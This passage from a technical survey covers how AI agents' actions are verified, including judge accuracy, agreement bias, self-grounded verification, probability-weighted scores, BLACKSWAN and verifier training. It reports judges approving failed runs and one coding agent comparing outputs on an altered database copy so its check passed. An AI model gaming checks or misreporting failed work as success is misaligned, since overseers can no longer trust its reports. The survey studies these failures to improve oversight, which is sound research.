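The two F1 columns aren't directly comparable, because F1 tends to be lower for rare events and fewer than one step in ten was wrong. The middle column is easier to interpret. The best judge missed 57% of the wrong steps, and CUAJudge with the small Qwen model missed 87%, although its F1 on whole runs was only eight points lower.

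These figures imply that the best judge accepted about 96% of the right steps and 57% of the wrong ones (a false-yes rate of 0.57). If it made the same errors on an agent's candidates, 40% of which were right, a random choice among the approved ones would be right about 53% of the time. That would be a modest improvement over 40%, though the judge seems to do fairly well on whole runs. Ordinary runs might give better figures, because Wan and colleagues chose runs with unclear outcomes. A human expert's F1 for whole runs was only 82.2%.

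Models that judge final outcomes more accurately also tend to judge single steps more accurately. Across the models in AgentProcessBench, the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.81. It is therefore reasonable to use results on finished runs to shortlist verifiers, but those results don't show how accurate each verifier will be on single steps. Some models that judged about 57% of outcomes correctly differed widely in their accuracy on steps.

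An agent's verifier also has to score an action without its result. *Web-Shepherd*'s fine-tuned verifier sometimes gave a low score to scrolling down when the needed information was just below the visible part of the page. If the agent had scrolled, a judge of the finished run would have had that information.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) gives some evidence that scoring is difficult partly because the scorer doesn't see each action's result. It adds a second model that predicts what each candidate will do to the page, and gives the scorer these predictions along with the actions. This improved the ranking of actions compared with scoring the actions alone, and the agent completed more tasks on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks. A model trained to reproduce the whole next page may mostly repeat what hasn't changed, so the researchers rewarded predictions that let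 another model tell the action's true result from the result of an alternative action.

A cleaner test would have a judge score the same actions twice, once with their real results hidden and once with them visible. The difference in accuracy would show how much of the judge's accuracy on finished runs depends on hindsight.

### Whether accuracy on labels predicts task success

*Web-Shepherd* measured both accuracy on labelled actions and success on complete tasks. An agent sampled five actions at each step on WebArena-Lite and performed the one with the highest score. The table shows the results alongside each scorer's mean reciprocal rank on the WebArena items with text input.

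| Scorer | Rank score on labelled actions | Tasks completed, GPT-4o-mini as policy | Tasks completed, GPT-4o as policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 0.344 | 15.8% | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini with checklist | 0.600 | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Fine-tuned 3B | 0.911 | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Fine-tuned 8B | 0.978 | 34.5% | 39.4% |

The scorers come in the same order in every column, which suggests that the labelled test can be used to compare verifiers without running an agent. But it doesn't show how much a better verifier will help the agent. The 8B verifier ranked the person's action first at every step in 85% of the labelled tasks, compared with 60% for the 3B verifier. With GPT-4o-mini as the policy, however, the agent completed only four more tasks out of 165 with the 8B verifier than with the 3B one.

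A scorer's accuracy on labelled actions also doesn't show whether using it will help at all. GPT-4o-mini with a checklist made almost no difference when it scored its own proposals, but the stronger GPT-4o policy completed about eight fewer tasks with the same scorer. The scorer's accuracy on the labelled actions was the same in both cases. The results differed because GPT-4o's own first choices were often better than the scorer's.

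Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used models from their benchmark to choose among eight candidate actions on GTA and BFCL. Models with higher accuracy on the labelled pairs generally improved the agent more, and those below 50% often made it worse. Many open models scored below 50%, so a builder could rule them out with little compute by testing them on labelled pairs.

Step accuracy was less closely linked to good choices when Fan and colleagues used judges to choose among eight finished runs for each GAIA task. They kept the runs that the judge labelled successful, then used its step labels to choose among them. DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled 60.2% of GAIA steps correctly with reasoning and 61.8% without it. With reasoning, it picked a correct run for 64.2% of tasks, compared with 49.1% without it, the same as a majority vote. Gemini 3 Flash labelled 73.8% of steps correctly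 but picked a correct run for only 58.5% of tasks. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, which would make the gap between the two DeepSeek versions eight tasks and the gap between DeepSeek with reasoning and Gemini three. The three-task gap could easily be chance. Even so, Gemini's 14-point lead in step accuracy didn't guarantee better choices.

Such mismatches arise partly because average accuracy counts every step equally, while the outcome of a task may depend on a few difficult ones. They may also arise because the labelled steps don't resemble the agent's own. In WebRewardBench, each item follows a person's correct actions, but an agent often has to choose its next action after making several mistakes. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use runs, includes runs from many agents because agents act and fail in different ways.

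Most public results for the newest models cover finished runs rather than single decisions. The strongest general models in the tests of unexecuted web actions and tool calls were GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) provides a newer set of 3,000 single decisions from search, terminal and programming tasks, sorted into critical, exploratory and noisy ones. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned the labels and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed them, so a high score would show that a model agrees with those two, including in any tendency they share to approve what an agent did.

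## How off-the-shelf verifiers go wrong, and repairs that need no training

A builder who can't train a verifier can still change the question it is asked, its rating scale, the number of verdicts it gives or the evidence it receives. Each change repairs a different kind of error, so the builder first has to find out which errors the verifier makes. In most of the experiments behind these repairs, verifiers judged finished runs. The results show which changes are worth trying on proposed actions, but the gains may be larger or smaller than for finished runs.

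### Approving whatever the agent did

Agreement bias is a judge's tendency to approve what an agent has done or proposes to do. A verifier with this bias approves nearly all correct actions but also has a high false-yes rate. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) measured the bias on about 1,300 runs by two agents. One agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, completed 47% of the 910 tasks in VisualWebArena, a set of simulated websites where many tasks involve pictures. The other, UI-TARS-1.5, completed 22% of the tasks in OSWorld, which covers desktop software. The judges received the actions and screenshots and labelled each run a success, a partial success or a failure. The researchers counted partial successes as failures. They took the correct labels from test scripts, after fixing errors in the VisualWebArena scripts.

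The table shows what share of runs each judge approved, for seven of the 14 judges, first with an ordinary prompt and then with the researchers' two-step method.

| Judge | Successful runs approved, ordinary → two-step | Failed runs approved, ordinary → two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% → 90% | 66% → 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% → 92% | 60% → 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% → 89% | 56% → 46% |
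| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 45% → 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% → 87% | 36% → 22% |
| o4-mini | 88% → 86% | 29% → 18% |
| GPT-5 | 86% → 85% | 22% → 13% |

These judges are all older than the current frontier models, and the bias was generally weaker in the stronger judges. But GPT-5 still approved more than a fifth of the failed runs.

In one failed run, the agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant in a category with the word "killer" on its packaging. It searched for the product, put the first result in the cart and stopped, without comparing prices or checking out. The judge labeled this a success and wrote that the agent had found the cheapest one. Yet given only the task and the first screenshot, the same model could describe how a shopper would normally do the task.

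Andrade and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training, in which models learn to satisfy human raters and to recall facts only when a prompt presents them in certain ways, but they tested neither explanation. They found that the bias is more than a model's preference for its own writing, because it also appeared when the judge and the agent came from different model families, and because the judges didn't see the agent's written reasoning.

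The bias was worse when the agent was stronger than its judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash approved 58% of the failed VisualWebArena runs by a GPT-4o agent, but 72% of those by the more successful Gemini 2.5 agent. Upgrading the policy while keeping the old verifier may therefore raise the false-yes rate.

The two-step method is called self-grounded verification (SGV). In the first step, the model receives the task and the opening screenshot, but none of the agent's actions, and describes how people usually accomplish such tasks. In the second, it receives that description with the record of the run and gives a verdict. With SGV, the share of failed runs that the judges approved fell by up to 25 percentage points, and their accuracy rose by 4 to 14 points. The judges also rejected a few more successful runs.

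Suppose 40% of candidate actions were right and Gemini 2.5 Flash made errors on them at the same rates. By the formula from the section on accuracy, a random choice among the actions it approved would be right 58% of the time without SGV and 71% with it. For GPT-5, the figures would be 72% and 81%. Switching to GPT-5 would therefore help about as much as adding SGV to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a builder could do both.

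The description and the verdict have to come from separate prompts. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both in answer to a single prompt, it approved 51% of the failed VisualWebArena runs, compared with 53% without a description. Using two prompts with nearly the same wording reduced the rate to 33%, and writing the first prompt specifically for the description reduced it to 29%. Andrade and colleagues explain that after seeing the run, a model tends to describe the usual method in a way that fits what the agent did.

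Several more obvious repairs did little for the same judge. It approved 52% of the failed runs with a majority vote over eight verdicts, 47% with detailed criteria for web tasks in the prompt, and 56% with access to web search. Removing the "partial success" label, so that the judge could answer only yes or no, worsened the bias, raising the share from 53% to 64%. A yes-or-no action verifier may have the same problem, so a builder could try adding a middle answer such as "partly" and treating it as a no.

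A builder could also require stronger evidence before approving a run. Andrade and colleagues collected eight verdicts on each run and approved it only if the share of favourable verdicts was high enough, using 605 labelled runs to set the threshold. This reduced false approvals from 59% to 32%, but it also reduced the share of successful runs that the judge approved from 92% to 77%. Accuracy rose from 65% to 72%. SGV reached 76% with one verdict per run and no labelled data, and the two methods together reached 78%.

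SGV also helped agents complete more tasks. On VisualWebArena, a judge checked each run when the agent declared it finished and sent the agent back with written feedback if the task seemed incomplete. The agent completed 45% of tasks without a judge, 46% with the ordinary judge and 54% with SGV, which used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone. On OSWorld, where the judge intervened every five steps, the corresponding completion rates were 22%, 24% and 27%.

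The stricter judge wrongly rejected a successful run on 7.4% of the VisualWebArena tasks, but only 0.8% of tasks turned from success into failure, because the agent could continue working and usually still finished the task. A verifier that discards the right candidate action may do more harm, since the agent then performs a wrong one.

Andrade and colleagues did not use SGV to rank proposed actions. A builder could try this by first asking the model to describe a sensible next step, given the task, the history and the current screen, and then including that description in every candidate's prompt. This would add one call per step, however many candidates there are. The description may cover only the usual route, which could lead the verifier to reject an equally good one, such as using the search box instead of the menu. SGV also can't correct the model's perception errors. In one failure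 that remained, both the agent and the verifier miscounted the objects in a picture.

### Scores that don't separate the candidates

A verifier that recognises the right action is of little use if it scores the others just as high. Dai and colleagues observed that GPT-4, as V-Droid's off-the-shelf verifier, often gave high scores to several actions at once or low scores to all of them. The untrained Llama's scores were too close together to tell actions apart, especially when there were many candidates. Dai and colleagues did not report how often these problems occurred, but they are consistent with V-Droid's low success rates with both models.

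Low scores for every candidate do no harm if the candidates are ranked correctly, unless the agent needs a minimum score to act and keeps stopping to ask for help. Several high scores are a problem with or without a minimum, because small and possibly random differences between them decide what the agent does.

Part of the problem may be V-Droid's question, which is whether an action is helpful for completing the task. On many screens, several actions are. To share a file, a user could press and hold its name, open a menu or scroll to find another button. "Yes" may be correct for all three, but then the agent can't use the answers to choose between them. Asking how far an action advances the task would suit ranking better.

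A rating scale doesn't always spread the scores, however. Andrade and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate from 1 to 10 how confident it was that each VisualWebArena run had succeeded. It gave 74% of the runs a score at the top of the scale, although fewer than half had succeeded. They then used labelled runs to convert the ratings into realistic probabilities, but accuracy rose only from 63% to 65%, because no conversion can separate two runs with the same rating. By changing how the model judged the runs, SGV cut the share of top scores to 55% and raised accuracy to 72%.

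Kwok and colleagues found a similar pattern with robot videos. An earlier method, TOPReward, measures a robot's progress by the probability that a model assigns to "true". This probability tended to rise to 1.0 almost immediately and stay there, so it couldn't distinguish a half-finished task from a finished one. Given two videos, TOPReward with Qwen 3.6 identified the one with more progress 74.7% of the time. The same model was right 81.5% of the time when it rated the videos on a 20-level scale and the researchers averaged the levels, weighted by their probabilities. The prompts also differed, which may explain some of the gain.

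A builder can check for this problem by having the verifier score logged candidates twice. If the scores usually change between runs by as much as the gap between the two highest, chance often decides which action the agent performs.

### Ratings that tie

Whole-number ratings often tie, but the model's probabilities for each rating contain more detail than the rating it writes. Suppose a model rates two candidates from 1 to 5. It gives the first a probability of 0.9 for "5" and 0.1 for "4", and the second 0.6 for "5" and 0.4 for "4". Both get a 5 if only the most likely rating counts, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.9 and 4.6.

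LLM-as-a-Verifier, the method of Kwok and colleagues, uses such averages. For a task x and a run τ, the score is

R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) φ(v_g).

Here v_g is one of G rating levels, φ(v_g) is its numeric value, and p is the probability the model assigns to it. The model judges the run K times on each of C criteria, and the score is the average of these judgments. The scale has 20 levels, written as letters so that each level's probability can be read from a single token. The prompt contains two runs, and the model rates both.

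One case shows how the averaging works. An agent had to rewrite a slow database query so that it ran faster but gave the same output. In the successful run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the failed run, the agent gave up on the original query and made its comparison using an altered copy of the database. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the two runs, its reasoning reliably identified this flaw but described it as a minor difference. Kwok and colleagues repeated the comparison 100 times with each type of score:

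| Score | Successful run higher | Tie | Failed run higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average over 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average over 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

If an agent broke the 88 ties by tossing a coin, it would choose the successful run about 56 times in 100. The averages did better than that, so they contained useful information, but they also ranked the failed run higher 23 or 31 times, which the whole-number ratings never did. Repeating the whole-number ratings would have worked too. If each rating had a 12% chance of favouring the successful run and otherwise tied, at least one of 16 would favour it 87% of the time. The average over 20 levels did nearly as well with a single call.

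Averaging 16 whole-number ratings per run reduced the share of tied pairs in Terminal-Bench from 26.7% to 5.5%. Probability-weighted scores never tied, and a single one was about as accurate as 16 whole-number ratings, so probability weighting can save many calls.

Its gain in accuracy is less clear, because Kwok and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the successful run scores higher, which makes every tie an error. A real agent would still choose one of the tied runs and be right about half the time. In their test of GPT-5.5, whose provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, they had the model write its reasoning and a whole-number rating, then gave the reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used Gemini's probabilities for the score. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 80.1%. But GPT-5.5's ratings had tied in 10.9% of the pairs, and breaking those ties at random would have raised its accuracy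 to about 80.4%. Adding the second model therefore had no visible benefit beyond breaking ties.

The averaged scores, combined with repeated judgments and separate criteria, helped choose among finished runs. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.1% of its runs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older, cheaper and weaker model, chose among five runs per task, success rose to 86.5%, where perfect choices would have given 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, three models attempted each problem once and succeeded 76.1% of the time on average. Gemini's choices raised this to 78.2%, out of a possible 84.4%. The gains were 38% and 25% of what was possible, or three of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and about ten of the SWE-bench Verified problems.

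When a provider reveals token probabilities, averaging is worth using because it removes ties with almost no overhead. A builder would need to compare it with random tie-breaking before concluding that it also scores actions more accurately.

### Verdicts that change from one call to the next

Averaging K judgments of the same action reduces random variation. If the judgments are independent, the variance of the average falls in proportion to 1/K. Averaging does not remove an error that the model makes every time.

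In the Terminal-Bench comparisons by Kwok and colleagues, accuracy rose from 74.7% with one judgment to 77.5% with 16, and most of the gain came from the first few. Peng and colleagues had six models check research reports and coding runs against single criteria, and three to five votes gave most of the benefit there too. Majority voting helped more on the coding runs than on the reports. Repetition helped much more with the robot videos, where accuracy rose from 81.5% with one judgment to 87.4% with eight.

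Voting can do harm when most verdicts on an item are wrong. A majority of five independent verdicts is right 94% of the time if each verdict is right 80% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. This is why voting barely affected agreement bias. Andrade and colleagues found that a single verdict was right only 48% of the time on the failed VisualWebArena runs, so voting would correct some mistakes and make others more likely.

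A builder can find out whether asking the model repeatedly will help by collecting ten verdicts on each of a few dozen labelled actions. If the wrong verdicts are scattered among right ones, taking a vote over a few verdicts should remove many of the errors. If the model approves the same wrong action all ten times, the builder needs a different prompt, better evidence or another model.

Repeating judgments also takes a lot of computation when there are many candidates. For their main results, Kwok and colleagues judged each pair of runs eight times on each of three criteria, or 24 times. An agent that scored 50 actions separately this way would need 1,200 judgments for a single step. It could instead score every action once and repeat the judgment only for the highest-scoring ones.

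### Questions that are too broad or too strict

"Is this run correct?" combines several questions, and a model's score may reflect only the most noticeable one. Kwok and colleagues divided it into three: whether the run met all the task's requirements, whether the output had the expected format, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. Each criterion alone ranked 75.2–76.4% of the Terminal-Bench pairs correctly, and the average of the three ranked 78.3%.

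For a proposed action, the criteria could be whether the action does what the policy intends, whether it respects every condition in the user's request, and whether the agent is ready for it. In the earlier example of a print order, tapping "Submit" with the number of copies left at two would meet the first criterion but not the second. If the scores were averaged, high scores on the other criteria could hide that failure. For actions that can't be undone, it would be safer to block the action if any one criterion gets a low score.

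The prompt's wording also determines how much evidence a model needs to answer yes. Peng and colleagues compared their normal prompt with a lenient one, which accepted equivalent wording, and a strict one, which required the criterion to be met explicitly and completely. The table shows the results for coding runs. The first column gives balanced accuracy on the full benchmark, and the other two give changes in points on a fifth of the benchmark.

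| Model | Normal prompt | Lenient prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3% | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.3% | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.8% | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 78.7% | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1% | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.0% | −5.2 | +11.8 |

The strict prompt helped the three weaker models and hurt the three stronger ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, lost 9.2 points. A simpler explanation is that a strict prompt helps a model that approves too much and hurts one that is already strict enough. A fifth of the coding part is only about 170 checks. Each check tests one run against one criterion, and several can concern the same run, so changes of two or three points could be chance. On the research reports, neither prompt changed any model's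 accuracy by more than four points.

Peng and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 was strict about coding runs but often accepted partial reasoning or near-matches in research reports. A builder therefore can't choose the prompt's wording from a model's reputation. To see whether the prompt should be stricter or more lenient, the builder can measure the false-yes rate and the share of right actions rejected on the agent's own logged steps.

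A strict prompt also makes a verifier more likely to reject useful detours, such as logging in. The prompt should therefore be strict only about the conditions an action must meet, and allow steps that only prepare for a later one.

### Facts that the prompt doesn't contain

A verifier sometimes approves a wrong action because its prompt lacks the fact that would show the mistake. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent has found the bill and the guest list, so charging every guest an equal share looks right. But one guest cancelled in a message that the agent hasn't read, and changing the rating scale or adding more votes wouldn't reveal this.

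Their system, BLACKSWAN, has the agent look for evidence against an action before performing it. It does this only for actions that change something, such as sending a payment request, and lets actions that only read information go ahead. For the dinner bill, the procedure could work like this:

1. The model states what the proposed action should achieve, for example that everyone who attended receives a request for an equal share.
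2. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong and links each one to a part of the action's code. One suspicion might be that the list of names includes someone who didn't come. The model can't look anything up at this stage.
3. The agent tests each suspicion against what it has already seen, or reads more information, such as the guests' messages. It marks the suspicion as true, false or deferred. "Deferred" is for doubts that can't be settled in advance, such as whether the network will fail.
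4. If any suspicion is true, the agent abandons the action and writes a new one in light of the evidence. If none is true, it performs the action.

Oh and colleagues tested BLACKSWAN on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate nine simulated apps. The table shows the share of the 417 harder tasks that an agent completed using the general model Qwen3.5-27B with one worked example in the prompt.

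| Method | With extended reasoning | Without extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No check before acting | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACE, which supplies notes from training tasks | 65.5% | 56.3% |
| ACCORD, which checks that an action's conditions hold | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| BLACKSWAN | 84.7% | 81.5% |

With extended reasoning, BLACKSWAN beat the strongest alternative, ACCORD, by 14.9 points, using the 69.8% that ACCORD's developers had reported. Oh and colleagues rebuilt ACCORD from its description because the code wasn't public, and their version reached only 63.5%. Without extended reasoning, BLACKSWAN's lead was 25.2 points, but part of that lead depended on the number of worked examples in the prompt. ACCORD rose from about 55% with one example to 69% with three, while BLACKSWAN's result hardly changed, leaving a lead of about 12 points.

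The order of the steps mattered. In a separate comparison, the agent completed 81.6% of the tasks when the model wrote down how the action could be wrong before looking anything up, and 72.7% when the model formed its suspicions while searching. It completed 76.0% when the model instead wrote down the conditions that had to hold. Looking for evidence against an action therefore helped only when the model committed to its suspicions first. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model that forms doubts while it searches tends to raise ones it expects to resolve easily. SGV similarly has the model describe good behaviour before it sees what the agent did.

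BLACKSWAN also raised success with three other models, from 12.2% to 27.6% with the small Qwen3-4B, from 53.0% to 73.9% with MiniMax M2.7, and from 77.5% to 83.5% with GLM-5.3-Flash. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Qwen3.5-27B's success rose from 38.1% to 50.8%. Qwen3-4B, the weakest model, did worse with ACCORD, a check that looks for supporting evidence, than with no check, completing only 8.6% of the AppWorld tasks.

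The checks are expensive, partly because BLACKSWAN rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. On three of the four models, the agent completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as without checks, but at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. BLACKSWAN rejected the action that ends a task far more often in tasks that eventually failed (20.7%) than in those that succeeded (2.9%). Checking that action is the last chance to notice that the agent has left something undone. Such omissions were the most common error, and checks of individual changes can't catch them.

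AppWorld suits this approach because an agent can use code to read a user's messages or bank records without changing anything. A phone agent would have to leave the current screen to look for evidence, which takes time and could lose a half-completed form. The method also works poorly when the request is ambiguous, because the model may flag the same uncertainty in every new proposal. Oh and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask the user in such cases.

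BLACKSWAN examines one action at a time and produces no scores, so it can't rank candidates. An agent could rank them with a score that takes little compute, then run BLACKSWAN's full check on the top candidate only if that action changes something that can't be undone. That would limit the compute needed, but Oh and colleagues did not test this.

### When an untrained verifier beats trained ones

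The strongest evidence that a verifier may not need fine-tuning comes from a test on robot videos. Kwok and colleagues took 500 pairs of videos from RoboRewardBench, with each pair showing two attempts to follow the same instruction, and asked which attempt made more progress.

| Verifier | Training for robot tasks | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B, average over 20 levels, eight judgments | none | 87.4% |
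| Qwen 3.6 35B, same method, one judgment | none | 81.5% |
| RoboReward-8B | about 45,000 episodes | 81.4% |
| Robometer-4B | about 1 million comparisons | 78.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, whole-number ratings | none | 70.8% |

A six-point lead over 500 pairs is unlikely to be due to chance. How the researchers read the scores made a larger difference than training did, since the same untrained model ranged from 70.8% to 87.4% depending on the method. A builder who tried only whole-number ratings would have concluded that this model was worse than both trained ones.

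The comparison still favours the untrained model, which has more than four times as many parameters as RoboReward-8B. Its lead also depends on eight judgments per pair; with one, the two models were equal. The scoring method can also improve trained verifiers. When Kwok and colleagues applied it to RoboReward-8B in a different test, matching people's ratings, the model's average error fell from 1.11 to 0.72. They did not report how well RoboReward-8B would choose between videos using this method.

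More importantly for an agent, the videos showed finished attempts rather than proposed movements, so the verifier could see where each object ended up. When Hsieh and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra choose between proposed movements, it did no better than a tiny trained network, but they didn't use averaged ratings or repeated judgments. Testing both methods on proposed movements, with the trained verifier scored the same way, would show how much of the need for fine-tuning comes from the task and how much from poor scoring.

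## Training a verifier

A verifier has to learn from wrong actions as well as right ones, but most recordings of completed tasks contain only successes. A model trained only on successes could mark every action as correct and never make a training error. The builder therefore needs a supply of wrong actions, and their source largely determines which mistakes the verifier learns to recognise and how many of its training labels are wrong.

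### Finding wrong actions

V-Droid is trained on pairs of one right and one wrong action. A person marks the right action on the list of candidates that V-Droid already makes at each step, and every other action on the list counts as wrong. In the first round, annotators working with Dai and colleagues did this by hand, which took about four minutes per task and five hours in all, and gave 9,000 pairs. In later rounds, V-Droid attempted the tasks itself and people mainly corrected its errors, which took about a minute per task. The final set has 110,000 pairs from more than 90 apps.

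Some of the unchosen actions would also have worked. If the annotator opened a settings page through a menu, tapping the search box is labeled as wrong. With 50 candidates and one such alternative, only one of the 49 pairs has the wrong label, but that pair compares two plausible actions, which is where a verifier most needs correct labels. In the later rounds, people checked the steps where V-Droid's scores were ambiguous, so they could miss mistakes that it scored confidently. The agent continued until it completed the task, so most of the remaining errors are probably needless steps rather than ones that made the task fail.

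A program that can solve a task can also list every correct action. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses such programs to accept any action equivalent to the solver's choice. Phone tasks rarely have a solver, but annotators could mark acceptable alternatives so that training excludes them.

Most of the wrong actions on a phone screen are easy to reject, because no sensible agent would propose them. Singhi and colleagues instead had OpenAI's o3 generate plausible mistakes by rewriting successful runs as failures, using about 4,500 runs from LangR and 6,500 from ALFRED. In the tennis racket task from the introduction, the robot also has to turn on a lamp. In o3's version, it looks for a baseball bat and turns the lamp off. o3 then wrote an explanation and a verdict for every action in both versions of each run, and the researchers sampled equal numbers of right and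 wrong actions from them.

The model was told to generate mistakes that a real agent might make, such as fetching an orange instead of an apple, or forgetting to open the microwave. It was also told that a different object isn't always a mistake, since a floor lamp and a desk lamp both satisfy a request for a lamp. Some of the labels are still debatable. In the racket example, searching for the lamp is labeled right although the robot still has no racket. In another example, searching for the table is labeled wrong when the robot is carrying a wine bottle instead of a vase. Both labels are defensible, but a verifier has to learn the difference from examples like these. Because the same model generates and judges the mistakes, anything it gets wrong about the household affects both steps.

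Fixed rules can produce wrong actions with less computation. *OS-Oracle* replaces the correct click with clicks on other elements, taken from different quarters of the screen. Qian, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminator-Guided Embodied Planning for LLM Agent*, trained a verifier for simulated household and science tasks to give scores from 0 to 10. An expert's action gets 10 and an unrelated action gets 0. Actions from a model that imitates the expert get scores in between, based on how similar their wording is to the expert's action. Similar wording can mislead, because "open the fridge" and "close the fridge" differ by one word but have opposite effects.

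Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *GAIA* (a training system unrelated to the benchmark of that name), argue that such rules don't reproduce the mistakes agents make. They had two phone agents, UI-TARS 1.0 and 1.5, propose actions at the steps of recorded tasks, and labelled each proposal by whether it matched the recorded action. This gave about 270,000 labelled actions, half of them right, without new human annotation. The labels can be wrong, however. A good alternative to the recorded action counts as wrong, and a click within 14% of the screen from the recorded position counts as right, even if it lands on a neighbouring button.

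Li and colleagues collected real mistakes for ToolPRMBench in two ways. In the first, a model proposes an action at each step of a reference solution, and any proposal that differs from the reference is labelled wrong. The run then continues along the reference, so the model never has to act after its own mistakes. In the second, another model finds the first mistake in each failed run. These mistakes are more realistic, but the labelling model can pick the wrong step. *OS-Oracle* avoids failed runs for this reason. Three models voted on the benchmark's items to screen them, which removes some of the labelling errors from both methods.

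### Labels from the result of a task

All of these methods need a known right action, or a model that can supply one. Recording whether the task succeeded takes less work. Hsieh and colleagues trained their robot verifier this way, labelling every movement in a successful run a success and every movement in a failed run a failure. A good grasp is therefore labelled a failure if the robot later drops the object. Failed runs also tend to last longer and would otherwise dominate the training data, so the researchers picked a run at random and then picked one movement from it.

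The labelling errors average out over many runs, because the average label for a movement approaches the true chance of success after it, but this takes a lot of runs. Suppose one movement leads to success 80% of the time and another 75%. The robot would have to try each movement more than 500 times from the same situation for the difference to exceed two standard errors. A neural network needs fewer tries because it learns from similar situations together, but Hsieh and colleagues were unlikely to detect small differences with 100 runs per task.

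A more precise method restarts the policy from each step several times and uses the share of successes as the label:

label = (continuations that succeed) / N.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes this method for mathematics, where restarting means writing the rest of the solution again. For an agent, eight continuations from each step of a ten-step task would add 80 runs. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that robots can't use the method because nobody can return the room to an earlier state at will. A phone agent that has sent a real message can't return to an earlier state either. The method also gives a wrong step a high label if the policy usually recovers from it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that automatic step labels can be worse than those from people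 or language models, and that keeping only the labels on which different methods agree can make them more reliable.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to avoid the need for step labels. A model reads a finished solution or run, reasons about it, and gives a verdict on each step and on the whole. Training rewards the model only when its verdict on the whole is right. The paper argues that the model is more likely to reach the right overall verdict when its reasoning judges the steps correctly, so the reward improves the step verdicts too. This uses far fewer labels, but the model is trained on finished runs, whereas an agent's verifier has to judge a step before anyone knows how the run ends.

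In real use, even the result of a task is often unclear. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, collected about 152,000 pieces of work by coding agents, each running from a user's request until the agent finished. Their best measure of success was how much of the agent's code remained in the final version, which they could compute for only 4% of the pieces. They had o3 mark 24 behaviours in all of them, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated reply from the user, and trained a verifier to predict both the behaviours and success. Choosing among eight attempts at software problems with the verifier raised success by 15.9 points over choosing at random, counting only the problems where the choice could matter. The verifier judges whole pieces of work, but a builder could train one for single actions in the same way, using marks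 for common mistakes to supplement scarce data on outcomes.

### What the training rewards

V-Droid's training compares two actions from the same step. For a right action a⁺ and a wrong action a⁻ with scores τ(a⁺) and τ(a⁻), the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = −log σ(τ(a⁺) − τ(a⁻)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose pressing and holding a file name is right and scores 2.0, while tapping it is wrong and scores 1.5. The difference is 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. If tapping scored 3.0, the loss would be 1.31, and if it scored −1.0, the loss would be 0.05. Training therefore adjusts the scores most when the wrong action scores higher, and very little when the right action already scores much higher.

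The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two actions in a pair, which suits an agent that has to rank actions on one screen. Each score can be written as u + v, where u depends only on the screen and v also depends on the action. Both actions have the same u, so it cancels, and the verifier can reduce its loss only by learning what distinguishes the actions.

The GAIA verifier learns from single actions rather than from pairs. If p is the probability it gives to "correct", its loss is −log p for a right action and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. It can reduce this loss by learning that agents usually act correctly on simple screens, which doesn't help it choose between two actions on the same screen. Training on pairs also prevents a verifier from doing well by rejecting everything, because each pair contains one right and one wrong action. Wang, Fu and colleagues had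 to balance their data to prevent this.

Pairwise training also tolerates some disagreement among annotators. Suppose that in similar situations they choose action A over action B a share q of the time. The average loss is then lowest when

τ(A) − τ(B) = ln(q / (1 − q)).

If annotators choose each of two equally good actions half the time, the scores that best fit their choices are equal, as they should be. If they choose action A 70% of the time, A should score 0.85 higher, which is the log-odds of 70%. But if every annotator uses the menu out of habit, training teaches the verifier to score the search box as a wrong action, even if it works just as well.

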